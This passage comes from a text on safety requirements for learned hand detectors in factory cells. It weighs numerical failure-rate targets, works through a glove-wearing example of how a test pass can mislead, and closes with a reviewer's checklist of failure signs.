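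The argument against a numerical requirement is that the number may look more precise than anyone's knowledge of the workplace justifies. Suppose a detector fails on 1 in 20,000 bare-handed entries and 1 in 200 gloved ones. If 1% of the test entries are gloved, the overall rate is about 1 in 10,000, and the detector passes. If operators then wear gloves for 20% of entries in winter, the rate rises to about 1 in 960. The test result was correct for the mix of entries tested, but a larger test with the same mix would have been just as misleading. Hawkins and colleagues require performance requirements to be measurable, but they also warn that even a credible set of requirements is very hard to write for open surroundings.

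Supporters of numerical requirements can reply that the specification should set separate limits for bare and gloved hands, and the company should measure how often people wear gloves. Someone noticed the tenfold difference only because they had the figures. A requirement written in words would have the same gap, but nobody could tell how large it was.

Opponents can answer that this works only for conditions someone has listed. If the supplier changes the gloves next year, the file will still contain the old figure, and a manager who sees that the detector met its target will have less reason to check.

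A learned component's failure rate is much stronger evidence in a factory cell, where the company controls the light, the gloves and the layout, than in a home, where nobody can list all the conditions. In a home, physical limits on speed, force or temperature are more dependable. In both settings, a detector whose failure rate exceeds the specified limit should not go into service, but meeting that limit is only one of the checks it must pass.

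### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can check for the signs in the right-hand column by reading the documents or visiting the cell, without rerunning any tests.

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| What may the whole system do wrong, how often, and who agreed to this? | The only figures are detector scores, or only the developers have signed |
| Would the system be safe with the worst detector that meets the written requirements? | A detector that misses a hand completely could still pass |
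| What does the argument assume about the operators, and who will check it after installation? | The file names no person and no date for the check |
| What counts as one trial? | The report gives the number of frames but not of entries, people or gloves |
| Did the team keep the verification data out of development? | The team retrained after a failed test and then passed on the same recordings |
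| Do the tests and certificates cover the version and the cell that will go into service? | The version numbers differ, or someone measured the delay on an office computer |
| What protects the operator when the detector is confidently wrong? | Every safeguard depends on the detector's own output |
| Which conditions did the team exclude, and what keeps them from occurring? | The file excludes gloves, and a box of gloves stands beside the belt |
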